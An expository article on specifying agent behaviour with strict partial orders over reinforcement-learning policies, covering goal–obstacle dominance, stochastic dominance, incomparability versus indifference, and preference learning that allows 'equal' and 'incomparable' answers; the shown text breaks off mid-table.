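# Strict partial orders over policies: specifying what an agent should do when its goals conflict

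## Policies, rewards and preferences that leave some pairs unranked

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A strict partial order over policies ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and a designer has to choose that reward. Suppose the designer wants the agent to arrive soon and break nothing on the way. The designer may see that one policy is worse than another without knowing how much breakage to accept to save a minute. A partial order lets the designer write down the clear comparisons and leave the other pairs unranked.

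### States, policies and return

In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent is in some state at each time step, takes an action and moves to a next state. The transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each next state, depend only on the current state and action. This is what "Markov" means, and it requires the state to include whatever in the past still matters for the future.

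A small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence is a recurring example in this literature. It is four cells wide and three high, with one wall cell, one goal cell and one lava cell (fire in some versions). *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The goal and the lava are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters either one stays there. That leaves nine cells in which the agent can choose among four directions, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies that pick one fixed direction per cell, and about 34 billion pairs of such policies.

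A scalar Markov reward is one number per step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. To judge a whole run, the usual practice is to add up the rewards with a discount:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now counts for about 0.59, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Because moves are random, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The expected return from the start state is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy is any policy that maximizes it.

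Ranking policies by expected return leaves no pair unranked, because each policy gets a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

(Textbooks also speak of a "partial ordering over policies" and mean something else by it. There, one policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected return is at least as high from *every* state, not just from the start. Two policies can fail that test in both directions, but in a finite problem some policy always comes out on top, and the reward has already settled every trade-off between goals.)

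### Where chance makes trade-offs

A goal–obstacle task has good end states (goals) and bad end states (obstacles), and all other states are background. If moves never slip, preferences over policies are easy to write down. Zhou, Sowerby and Littman (2022), in *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions*, the first version of the same work, spell them out:

- Reaching a goal in fewer steps is better than reaching one in more.
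- Reaching a goal is better than not reaching one.
- Wandering for ever in the background is better than hitting an obstacle.
- Hitting an obstacle later is better than hitting it sooner.

Reaching a goal at step 4 is better than reaching one at step 9, which is better than never reaching an end state. That is better than reaching lava at step 12, which is better than reaching it at step 3. Two policies that reach the same kind of end state in the same number of steps are equally good. This ordering therefore compares every pair of policies, though one might dispute some of its rankings, such as placing a goal reached after a million steps above a lifetime of harmless wandering.

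This no longer works when moves can slip, because a policy then leads to a spread of outcomes. It has some probability of having reached the goal by step 5 and a higher one by step 6, and likewise for hitting the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and whether a 50% better chance of reaching the goal is worth a trip that takes 20% longer on average. They hold that no universal answer exists. That seems right, since a delivery robot whose obstacle is a puddle calls for a different answer from one whose obstacle is a staircase.

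A designer who ranks policies by expected return answers such questions, intentionally or not. Suppose the reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −p for hitting the obstacle, and 0 for every other step. If we read the percentages as percentage points and ignore timing for now, five extra points of goal probability add 0.05 to the expected return, and eight extra points of obstacle probability subtract 0.08p. The riskier policy therefore ranks higher if p is below 0.625 and lower if p is above it. Here p is the exchange rate, the weight on avoiding obstacles divided by the weight on reaching goals, and the designer sets it by choosing the rewards.

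Discounting adds time to this trade-off. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a careful policy always reaches the goal at step 5, for a return of 0.59. A hasty policy reaches the goal at step 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits the obstacle at step 3. With an obstacle penalty of p = 1, the hasty policy's expected return is 0.58, so the careful policy is preferred. With p = 0.5, it is 0.62, so the hasty policy is preferred. A designer who sets the penalty to −1 for convenience is therefore unknowingly deciding how much risk the agent should take.

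Some policies can be compared without deciding how much reaching the goal matters relative to avoiding obstacles. If one policy is more likely to reach the goal and gets there sooner, and is also less likely to hit an obstacle and does so later, it is hard to imagine a reason to prefer the other. Zhou and colleagues base their proposal on this idea, and their exact rule compares the two policies' chances at every time step. In the slippery grid, "always go right" has a slightly higher probability of reaching the goal than "always go left", but also a higher probability of ending in the lava, so the rule ranks neither above the other. A policy that heads for the goal from wherever the agent is ranks above "always go right", but not above "always go left", which still carries less risk of lava.

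### Better, equal, or neither

A relation of this sort has a standard definition. Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B". The relation ≻ is a strict partial order if it is

- *irreflexive*: nothing is better than itself;
- *transitive*: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

Irreflexivity and transitivity together imply asymmetry. If A ≻ B and B ≻ A both held, transitivity would give A ≻ A, which irreflexivity forbids. The same reasoning excludes longer loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) instead treats asymmetry as part of what "better" means and derives irreflexivity from it.

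Philosophers dispute whether preferences must be transitive. The best-known argument that they must concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. As the encyclopedia entry points out, the argument assumes that she would always pay some sum for a better stamp. A designer has a simpler reason to insist on transitivity. If each of three policies is worse than another of the three, the preferences give no reason to pick any of them.

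Neither property requires every pair to be ranked. In a *complete order*, for any A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or the two are exactly equally good. If they are equally good, the designer is *indifferent*, and either option can replace the other in any comparison. If neither is better and they are not equally good, they are *incomparable*. Much of the literature assumes completeness for both people and artificial agents. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews the reasons for dropping this assumption.

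Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases a person asked "which is better?" will answer "neither". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone must choose between two equally successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a small increase in the lawyer's salary would make the law career better than the clarinet career. For a person who is really torn, the increase only makes the law career better than it was before, and the clarinet career is incomparable with both versions.

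Such an order can rule out options even though it leaves some pairs unranked. In the example, it eliminates the law career at the old salary because the same career at a higher salary is better, and this doesn't require putting a dollar value on music. The remaining options are *undominated*. One option dominates another if it is better under the order in use, and a policy is undominated, which many papers call Pareto-optimal, if no available policy dominates it. In the slippery grid, the goal-seeking policy does not dominate "always left", but Zhou and colleagues present another policy that does, so "always left" is not Pareto-optimal.

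If the number of policies is finite, at least one is undominated. A search for one can start at any policy and keep moving to a policy that dominates the current one until none does. Because the order has no loops, the search never returns to a policy it has left, so it must stop. Zhou and colleagues rely on this finiteness, although their definition of a policy allows random actions, which makes the number of policies infinite. As it stands, the argument covers only policies that pick one fixed action per state.

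The wording is also inconsistent for policies that the rule cannot compare. The paper's introduction uses the word "indifferent" for the proposed attitude towards them, while the later definitions treat them as incomparable. Only the later usage works. If every unranked pair were equal, the old law career would equal the clarinet, and the clarinet would equal the better-paid law career. The two law careers would then have to be equal, when one is plainly better. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* notes the same confusion in the French platform for university admissions.

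That 2017 paper describes indifference as the information that two things are equal, and incomparability as a lack of information. Calling two options equal therefore commits a person to more than leaving them unranked does.

Lack of information explains only some of the gaps in a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these gaps by whether anything could fill them. Some have exactly one right filling, which the person would find with more knowledge or reflection. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. A third kind cannot be filled because the person cannot compare the options on a common scale, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If a designer cannot rank the 5% and the 8% because she has not thought about them enough, further questions should close the gap. If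 the harms and benefits have no common scale, further questions will produce a number, but there is little reason to trust it. Often the gap can be left open. For example, a person who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

### Defining a task and conveying it

Deciding what the designer wants is separate from getting an agent to do it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using the example of Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she sets. The task-definition question is what a task is, and the task-expression question is which signal Alice can use to convey it to Bob. They suggest treating reward as an answer only to the expression question, whereas a common habit in reinforcement learning is to treat the reward function as the task itself.

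Naming a goal picks out the best behaviour but does not rank the failures. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with the Russell and Norvig grid, where the task is to "reach the goal as quickly as possible". An agent that walks straight into the fire and one that sits in the start cell forever both fail, but most people would much prefer the second. A partial order over policies can express that preference. Alice can mark some policies as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid strictly, and leave the rest unmarked.

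They also consider two other definitions of a task. One is a set of acceptable policies, which amounts to an order with only two levels. The other is a partial order over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up single runs. It suits instructions such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty". But answering the question about the 5% and the 8% requires comparing policies, because it concerns probabilities across many runs, and a single run either ends in the lava or doesn't.

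Separating the order over policies from the reward helps when an agent misbehaves. The order may be wrong, in which case Alice has to reconsider what she wants. Or the order may be right but the reward may not capture it, in which case she needs a different reward. Some orders can't be captured by any scalar Markov reward, and for those she needs a different kind of signal.

Abel and colleagues leave it to Alice to supply the order, but a toy grid has 34 billion pairs of policies, too many to order by hand. In a December 2022 preprint, Zhou and colleagues proposed a single rule that orders the entire policy space of a goal–obstacle task, so that the designer only has to say which states are goals and which are obstacles. Michael Littman is an author of both papers. Zhou and colleagues presented their work as a poster at a 2023 workshop on preference-based learning at ICML, a large machine-learning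 conference. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* published an expanded version in 2024, with Shreyas Sundara Raman as an additional author and more attention to how fast agents learn.

*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (2022) concerns agents with incomplete preferences over which goals they reach. In its toy example, one action leads to outcome F₁ with certainty, and another leads by chance to either F₂ or F₃, both of which are better than F₁. A planner that checks outcomes one at a time, looking for one it can guarantee, finds only F₁ and chooses the first action. The second action is better whichever outcome occurs, even if F₂ and F₃ are not ranked against each other.

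## Writing the preference as a strict partial order

Nobody can rank billions of pairs of policies by hand, so a designer needs a rule that takes any two policies and either ranks one above the other or gives no verdict. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the outcomes that matter, such as how a run ends and when.
2. Choose the statistics that describe a policy, meaning the numbers that say how likely each outcome is under it.
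3. State when one policy dominates another. The usual condition is that it is at least as good on every statistic and better on at least one.
4. Check that the resulting relation is irreflexive and transitive.

Most of the designer's judgement goes into choosing the outcomes and the statistics. An outcome left off the list has no effect on the order. If noise is not listed, a silent policy and a loud one with the same chances of reaching the goal and the lava count as equally good. The statistics can be coarse or fine. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which calls it unnatural to rank policies on a single line in some control problems, derives a partial order from two running averages, one of rewards and one of resets (fewer is better). Zhou and colleagues use much finer statistics, with two numbers for every time step.

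The condition in step 3 guarantees both properties, but the last step is still useful because small changes to that condition can break them. Suppose a designer finds the condition too strict and allows one extra percentage point of lava risk whenever the chance of reaching the goal rises by at least five points. Policy B then beats policy A with five more points of goal and one more of lava, C beats B by the same margin, and so on. After ten such swaps, the chance of reaching the goal is 50 points higher and the lava risk is 10 points higher. The rule does not rank the last policy above the first, because it allows only one extra point of lava risk, so transitivity fails. The designer could add the missing comparisons by hand, but she would then be accepting one lava point for every five goal points, which is the kind of exchange rate she was trying to avoid specifying.

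### The goal–obstacle rule

Fix a start state. For a given policy, let Gₜ be the probability that the agent has reached a goal by step t, and Oₜ the probability that it has hit an obstacle by step t. Goals and obstacles are absorbing, so neither number can fall as t grows. Policy A dominates policy B if

Gₜ(A) ≥ Gₜ(B) and Oₜ(A) ≤ Oₜ(B) for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

and at least one of these inequalities is strict at some t.

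No policy dominates itself, because dominance requires a strict inequality at some step and a policy's curves always equal themselves. For transitivity, suppose A dominates B and B dominates C. At every step, Gₜ(A) ≥ Gₜ(B) ≥ Gₜ(C) and Oₜ(A) ≤ Oₜ(B) ≤ Oₜ(C), so A is at least as good as C on both curves. At some step, A is strictly better than B on one of the curves. B is at least as good as C there, so A is strictly better than C and therefore dominates it.

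Two different policies can also have identical curves, for example if they differ only in a cell that the agent never enters. The rule treats them as equal, so a designer who accepts it is indifferent between them.

Anyone who has the transition probabilities can compute the curves. The policy fixes how likely each action is in each state, so averaging the transition probabilities over its actions gives the chance of moving from any state to any other in one step. The computation starts with probability 1 on the start state and applies these one-step probabilities repeatedly. After t steps, the total probability in goal states is Gₜ, and the total in obstacle states is Oₜ.

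Suppose a corridor has two cells, with the goal at the far end. In each cell the agent moves forward with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1 and falls into a hole with probability 0.1.

| Step | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | Goal, Gₜ | Hole, Oₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.768 | 0.207 |

The 0.64 at step 2, for instance, is the 0.8 that was in cell 2 at step 1, times the 0.8 chance of moving forward. The rule asks about infinitely many steps, but here a few go a long way. After step 3 only 0.025 of the probability is still in the corridor, so neither curve can ever rise by more than that. If two policies differ by more than what is left, the comparison is settled from there on. (If their curves approach the same limit, stopping early proves nothing and the comparison needs algebra.)

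Checking whether A dominates B requires the transition model, but writing the rule does not, so a designer can adopt the rule for a building she has never seen.

The published definition has a slip that matters when programming it. Zhou and colleagues define their two quantities as the probability of *being in* a goal or an obstacle at step t, then sum them from step 0 to t. An agent that has reached an absorbing goal is in it at every later step, so this sum counts the same arrival repeatedly. The proof in their appendix instead uses the probability of reaching the goal in *exactly* t steps, whose running sum is Gₜ. Their plots also require this version, since they show the sum on a scale from 0 to 1.

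The choice can change how two policies compare. Suppose a steady policy always reaches the goal at step 2, while a gamble reaches it at step 1 or step 3 with equal chances. The gamble is more likely to have reached the goal by step 1 (0.5 against 0) but less likely to have reached it by step 2 (0.5 against 1), so the two are incomparable. With the repeated counting, the totals at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2 for the steady policy and 0.5, 1 and 2 for the gamble, and they stay level afterwards, so the gamble dominates. That ranking would be wrong for a robot that has to arrive by step 2, because the gamble arrives late half the time.

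### Why the rule compares whole curves

If "never" counts as infinitely late, Gₜ is the probability of arriving by time t. Comparing two curves of Gₜ at every t is a standard tool called first-order stochastic dominance, which planners applied to arrival times long before it appeared in reward design.

*Path Planning under Time-Dependent Uncertainty* (Wellman, Ford and Larson, 2013) gives the example of a traveller going from Ann Arbor to Montreal by way of the railway station in Windsor. A bus reaches Windsor at exactly 13:30. A taxi arrives at some time between 13:10 and 14:00, all equally likely, so its average arrival time is 13:35, five minutes later than the bus. If the train leaves at 13:45, the bus is the better choice, because the taxi misses the train with probability 0.3. But if the train leaves at 13:25, the taxi is better, because it has a 0.3 chance of catching the train and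 the bus is certain to miss it. The curves showing each option's probability of having arrived by a given time cross at 13:30, so the better choice depends on when the train leaves, which the average arrival times don't take into account.

When the curves do not cross, one arrival time dominates the other. Wellman and colleagues cite the classical result that the dominant arrival time is preferable under any attitude to time, including a hard deadline, as long as arriving later is never better. A person with a hard deadline at step t cares only about Gₜ, so the rule compares the arrival times under every possible deadline. Any other preference for arriving early is a mixture of deadlines. For example, if a goal is worth 10 by step 2, 6 by step 4 and nothing later, that is the same as a deadline at step 2 worth 4 plus a deadline at step 4 worth 6. Discounting is also a mixture of deadlines,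 with a little value lost at each step. For obstacles, the argument is reversed because later is better.

A run reaches a goal at some step, hits an obstacle at some step, or never ends, so the goal and obstacle curves together determine the probability of every outcome. The ranking for a world without slips runs from the soonest goal at the top, through runs that never end, to the soonest obstacle at the bottom. First-order dominance on this ranking requires that, for every outcome, A has at least as high a chance as B of doing that well or better. The chance of doing at least as well as "goal at step t" is Gₜ, and the chance of doing better than "obstacle at step t" is 1 − Oₜ. The goal–obstacle rule is therefore exactly first-order dominance on the ranking of outcomes that Zhou and colleagues start from.

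So if A dominates B, anyone who accepts the ladder expects A to do at least as well as B, whatever values they put on the rungs and however they trade off goals against obstacles. This may not hold for someone who rejects part of the ladder, such as its preference for even a very late goal over harmless wandering.

The converse of this guarantee is false. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to amounts of reward, and notes that dominance implies a higher mean but a higher mean does not imply dominance. It also describes dominance as a strong requirement that is hard to enforce directly during learning, and its training method penalizes violations instead.

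Wellman and colleagues have a good argument, in their own setting, against using a less demanding rule that ranks more pairs. Their planner keeps every undominated path to each intermediate stop and discards the others. They prove that this never loses the best route, provided that setting off later cannot raise the chance of arriving by any given time. They also state that for any test that discards more, there is some network in which the discarded path would have led to an arbitrarily better route. A designer who doesn't yet know the deadline seems to be in much the same position, because each extra pair she ranks will be ranked wrongly for some deadline. Wellman and colleagues do allow that a path no single rival dominates might still lose to a mixture of several, since their argument covers only comparisons between two paths.

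### Five policies compared

Suppose a robot has five policies available from the same start.

- The *short path* ends at step 2, at the goal with probability 0.90 and at an obstacle with probability 0.10.
- The *middle path* ends at step 4, with probabilities 0.93 and 0.07.
- The *long path* ends at step 6, with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03.
- The *careless path* hits an obstacle at step 2 with probability 0.15 and otherwise reaches the goal at step 4.
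- *Waiting* never reaches either.

The curves only change at steps 2, 4 and 6. Each cell below gives Gₜ and then Oₜ.

| Policy | Steps 0–1 | Steps 2–3 | Steps 4–5 | Step 6 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Middle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.93 / 0.07 | 0.93 / 0.07 |
| Long | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Careless | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
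| Waiting | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Five policies make ten pairs:

- Short dominates careless. From step 2 on it has a higher chance of having reached the goal and a lower chance of having hit an obstacle.
- Middle dominates careless. Neither has reached the goal at step 2, but careless has already hit obstacles, and from step 4 middle is ahead on both curves.
- Long and careless are incomparable. Long always has the lower obstacle risk, but at steps 4 and 5 careless has probably reached the goal and long cannot have.
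- Short is incomparable with middle and with long. At step 2 it is ahead on goals and behind on obstacles, while the other two are still on their way.
- Middle and long are incomparable for the same reason at step 4.
- Waiting is incomparable with all four others, since it never hits an obstacle and never reaches the goal.

So the rule ranks two of the ten pairs and eliminates one policy. Allowing mixtures eliminates no others, because each of the four remaining policies has an advantage that no mixture of the other policies can match. Only the short path has a 0.90 chance of success by step 2, only the middle path has a 0.93 chance by step 4, only the long path ever reaches 0.97, and only waiting has no risk.

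The rule does not prefer long to careless because it has to allow for cases where the long path is too slow, such as when a robot is carrying something needed by step 5. This may look odd, since the long path ends with 0.97 on goals and 0.03 on obstacles, compared with 0.85 and 0.15 for careless, and most people would take it without much thought.

### Unranked pairs are not ties

Long is incomparable with both short and careless, yet short dominates careless, so incomparability is not transitive. Equality is transitive, so the unranked pairs cannot be ties, just as in the example of the clarinet and the two law careers. Zhou and colleagues call such pairs "indifferent" in their introduction, but that word does not fit their own rule.

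The same triangle appears in language model training. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compare computer programs by the tests they pass. One program ranks above another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Suppose there are three tests, and program 1 passes the first and second, program 2 only the third, and program 3 only the first. Program 1 ranks above program 3, and program 2 is incomparable with both. Scoring the incomparable pairs as ties would force programs 1 and 3 to tie as well, even though program 1 passes the same test as program 3 and one more.

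Counting passed tests avoids that tie, but it ranks program 1 above program 2, which the tests do not justify. To see whether this does harm, Yamashita and colleagues trained a small program generator on three variants of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program prints one word for multiples of one number, another for multiples of a second, and both words for multiples of both. They used 60 tests, one per input. When trained on the partial order, the generator reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs of each variant, after roughly 100,000 sampled programs. When rewarded for the share of tests passed, it reached that level in three of five runs for two of the variants and one of five for the third, even with 512,000 programs. The third variant used the numbers 3 and 11, so 33 was the only input that required both words. After 153,600 programs, the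 generator rewarded for the share of tests passed was passing 98% of them on average but almost never passed the one for 33.

The advantage is smaller on ordinary programming problems. With the same training method, comparing programs by the set of tests they pass, rather than the share, raised the proportion of fully solved problems from 42.0% to 44.7% for a small language model. For a larger one, the proportion rose from 67.4% to 67.9%, which is well within the variation between training runs. A drawback of the partial order is that the model learns nothing from a sampled group in which no program dominates another.

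One way to tell a tie from an unranked pair is to let the person being asked report either. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers to each comparison, following a scheme by the economists Eliaz and Ok: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. In their model, "equivalent" is the most likely answer when two options barely differ on any objective, and "incomparable" is the most likely when they differ a lot in opposite directions. Short and long are clearly in the second group, since they differ by four steps of travel and seven points of obstacle risk.

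The triangle also shows that an undominated policy need not be better than every dominated one. Zhou and colleagues write that the undominated policies are incomparable among themselves but all better than the dominated ones, but long is undominated and is not better than careless, which is dominated. Their own grid has another counterexample: the goal-seeking policy is undominated but is not better than "always left", which is dominated. In a finite set of policies, every dominated policy does have *some* undominated policy that is better than it. Short and middle are both better than careless, for example. Closing those two routes would make careless undominated, even though careless itself would not have changed.

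### Waiting

The order lets a robot stand still forever, which looks like a failure, unless some policy dominates waiting. Waiting has an obstacle probability of zero at every step, so a policy that dominates it must also have an obstacle probability of zero at every step, plus some chance of reaching the goal. A path that reaches the goal with probability 0.999999 and hits an obstacle with probability 0.000001 does not dominate waiting. The ladder allows for a person who finds obstacles so bad that this risk isn't worth taking, and the rule ranks one policy above another only when everybody on the ladder agrees.

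The "always left" policy in the Russell–Norvig grid amounts to waiting. In the textbook's layout, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and a leftward move can only slip up or down, so the agent never leaves the first column. Both of the policy's curves therefore stay at zero. Under "always right" from the same corner, the agent has about a 6% chance of ending at the goal and a 94% chance of ending in the lava. This fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that the two policies are incomparable, although almost everyone would find it easy to choose between them.

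(Their plots show this at a glance. For each policy they shade the area between Gₜ, drawn upwards from zero, and the obstacle curve, drawn upwards from −1. A policy dominates another if its shaded area covers the other's completely. "Always right" sticks out at the top, and "always left" at the bottom.)

In this grid, however, waiting is dominated. An agent can reach the goal without risking the lava by going up the first column and along the top row. Whenever a slip puts it next to the lava, it pushes against the wall, so that it can only slide up or down. This policy has the same zero lava curve as "always left", but its goal curve climbs towards 1, so it dominates "always left". The running example has no such safe route, so waiting is undominated there.

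A designer who wants the robot to move must directly add a judgement that ranks a path above waiting. Treating a time-out as an obstacle isn't enough. If waiting counted as a failure from step 20, it would still have no failures through step 19, while the short and careless paths do worse than that at step 2, the middle path at step 4 and the long path at step 6. Suppose the designer decides that even the careless path is better than waiting. The short and middle paths dominate the careless one, so by transitivity they are also better than waiting, which is now ruled out. The long path and waiting remain unranked because no chain of comparisons connects them, but the designer can add that comparison too if she has a preference. Each time she adds a judgement, she should add whatever transitivity implies and then check for loops. If she had also said that waiting was better than the short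 path, her judgements would form a loop and so contradict each other.

### How much agreement to demand

Every partial order on a finite set is the intersection of finitely many complete rankings, meaning it places one item above another exactly when all of those rankings do. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024), which builds orders over policies for goals that unfold over time, relies on this theorem.

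Two rankings are enough for the five policies. An impatient judge who ignores obstacles and halves the value of the goal for each step of delay would rank them short, middle, careless, long, waiting. A cautious judge who cares only about obstacles would rank them waiting, long, middle, short, careless. The judges agree only that short and middle are better than careless.

The order depends on the judges. If only the eventual chance of reaching the goal matters, and not the time taken, the impatient judge is replaced by one who ranks the policies long, middle, short, careless, waiting. This judge and the cautious one agree on six of the ten pairs, and only long and waiting are undominated. If we instead keep the full curves and add noise as a third consideration, and the careless path is quieter than the short and middle ones, then no pair is ranked and the order allows all five policies.

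Adding an objective can never create agreement about which of two options is better, and it usually removes some. If a separate fair coin flip decided which option was better on each of m objectives, the chance that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is one half for two objectives, about 1.6% for seven and about two in a million for twenty. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) finds the same tendency on artificial optimisation problems known as NK-landscapes, and points out that correlations between the objectives change the numbers. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites a study of such problems in which fewer than 5% of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

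The goal–obstacle rule can compare more policies than that count suggests, because its conditions are correlated. It imposes two conditions at every one of infinitely many steps, but a curve that can only rise and is far ahead at step 10 is very likely still ahead at step 11, so most of the conditions repeat one another. A separate concern such as noise or battery wear is not correlated with the others in this way, so each one the designer adds is likely to leave more pairs of policies unranked.

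Leaving noise out of the comparison treats it as irrelevant, but including it lets even a tiny difference in noise prevent one policy from ranking above another. The designer can compromise, and keep the order transitive, by recording only whether each policy stays below a threshold of, say, 70 decibels. This makes the statistic itself coarse, whereas the rule with the lava points failed because it ignored small differences between policies. If all five policies stay below the threshold, they are equal on noise, and short and middle dominate careless again.

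## Learning the order from people's comparisons

A designer who cannot write down a rule may still recognize the better of two trajectories. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses this ability. A person compares many pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each pair. The software then fits a utility function, which assigns a number to each trajectory, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and trains a policy to achieve high utility.

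Most of this work connects utilities to answers through the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Two trajectories with equal utilities each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A utility advantage of 2 raises that probability to 0.88, and an advantage of 4 raises it to 0.98. The fitted utility difference therefore depends on how consistently people rank the two trajectories, and it is large if they nearly always rank them the same way.

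The model has one utility function and allows only two answers to each comparison, so it always produces a complete order, even if the person had no such order in mind. Drago and colleagues say that when someone will not choose, the common practice is to attribute this to irrationality and discard the pair. They trace the practice to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others.

Discarding the pairs a person declines to rank doesn't keep the order partial. Suppose she judges the five policies of the earlier example by the goal–obstacle rule, and so ranks only two of the ten pairs. Those two answers fit every exchange rate, so they give no reason to prefer one. The fitted utility will still rank the other eight pairs.

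### The case against forcing a choice

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a utility theory that parallels the standard one but does not assume that a person can compare any two options. Aumann thought this assumption, like others in the theory, was inaccurate about real people. He also found it, unlike the others, "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose. Drago and colleagues apply this to preference learning, arguing that making someone decide between two options she cannot rank violates her rationality.

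Karni and Vierø (2020) give a medical example in *Comparative Incompleteness*. One treatment offers 20 more years of life at 70% quality, and another offers 15 at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 against 13.5, which seems to favor the longer life. But the multiplication assumes an exchange rate between length and quality of life, which the patient can't supply.

Because the patient has to take one of the treatments, she may pick one without judging either better. A learning algorithm that treats her pick as evidence of higher utility may then infer an exchange rate she doesn't hold and apply it to cases she never saw.

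Some experimental evidence supports letting people decline to choose. Miguel Costa-Gomes and others compared people who had to choose with people who could defer, and Drago and colleagues report that those who could defer chose more consistently. Some of the people who deferred did not fit the standard model of rational choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most of these people, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behavior better. In that model, a person chooses when one option on the menu is better than all the others and defers when none is.

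### Telling "equal" from "incomparable"

A single "skip" button would not be enough, because people could skip for either of two reasons. Drago and colleagues cite one experiment in which people deferred more often when the options conflicted, and another in which they did so when the options were about equally attractive.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue against the common belief in economics that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They show that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching a person's choices. Drago and colleagues base the four answers they allow on this distinction: better, worse, equal and incomparable.

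Karni and Vierø state an equivalent test. Two options are equal if exactly the same options are better than each. If neither is better and they fail this test, they are incomparable. In the five-policy example, the short and long paths are incomparable because a slightly safer short path, with 0.91 on goals and 0.09 on obstacles, is better than the original short path but not better than the long one. The test works only with a rich set of options. Among the original five policies, none is better than either path, so the test would wrongly classify the two as equal.

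Even when people explicitly answer "incomparable", they may do so because the options really conflict, or because they lack information or misunderstand the question. Drago and colleagues model the answer as a sign of conflict, with one parameter to account for a general tendency to give it. If people mostly give it because the video was unclear, the model will wrongly count their answers as conflict.

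### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues call their setting a *Markov decision process with comparisons*. It has states, actions, a fixed run length, and probabilities for starting states and transitions. Instead of a reward, it has a function that takes two trajectories and gives the probability of each of the four answers.

They assume that the person has a utility for each of d objectives, such as speed and safety. Write δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) for the first trajectory's utilities minus the second's. The answer probabilities depend only on δ, and they must behave sensibly at the extremes:

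- "Better" becomes the most likely answer as the first trajectory's advantage grows without limit, equally on every objective. "Worse" does the same in the mirror case.
- "Equal" is the most likely answer as all the differences shrink to zero.
- "Incomparable" becomes the most likely answer as the differences grow without limit, with some objectives favoring one trajectory and some the other.

The designer must specify the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number that can represent the order is hard even when the comparisons contain no noise. This number equals the smallest number of complete rankings whose intersection is the order, and even deciding whether three rankings are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

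Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score:

- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: κ√d · std(δ) + β

The probability of an answer is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four answers. Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, α and β set the person's general tendencies to answer "equal" and "incomparable", and κ is her sensitivity to conflict. With two objectives, the last score simplifies to κ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β.

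Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 1. One pair of trajectories has differences (2, 2), so the first trajectory is better on both objectives. Another pair has differences (2, −2), so the objectives conflict.

| | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2): score | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
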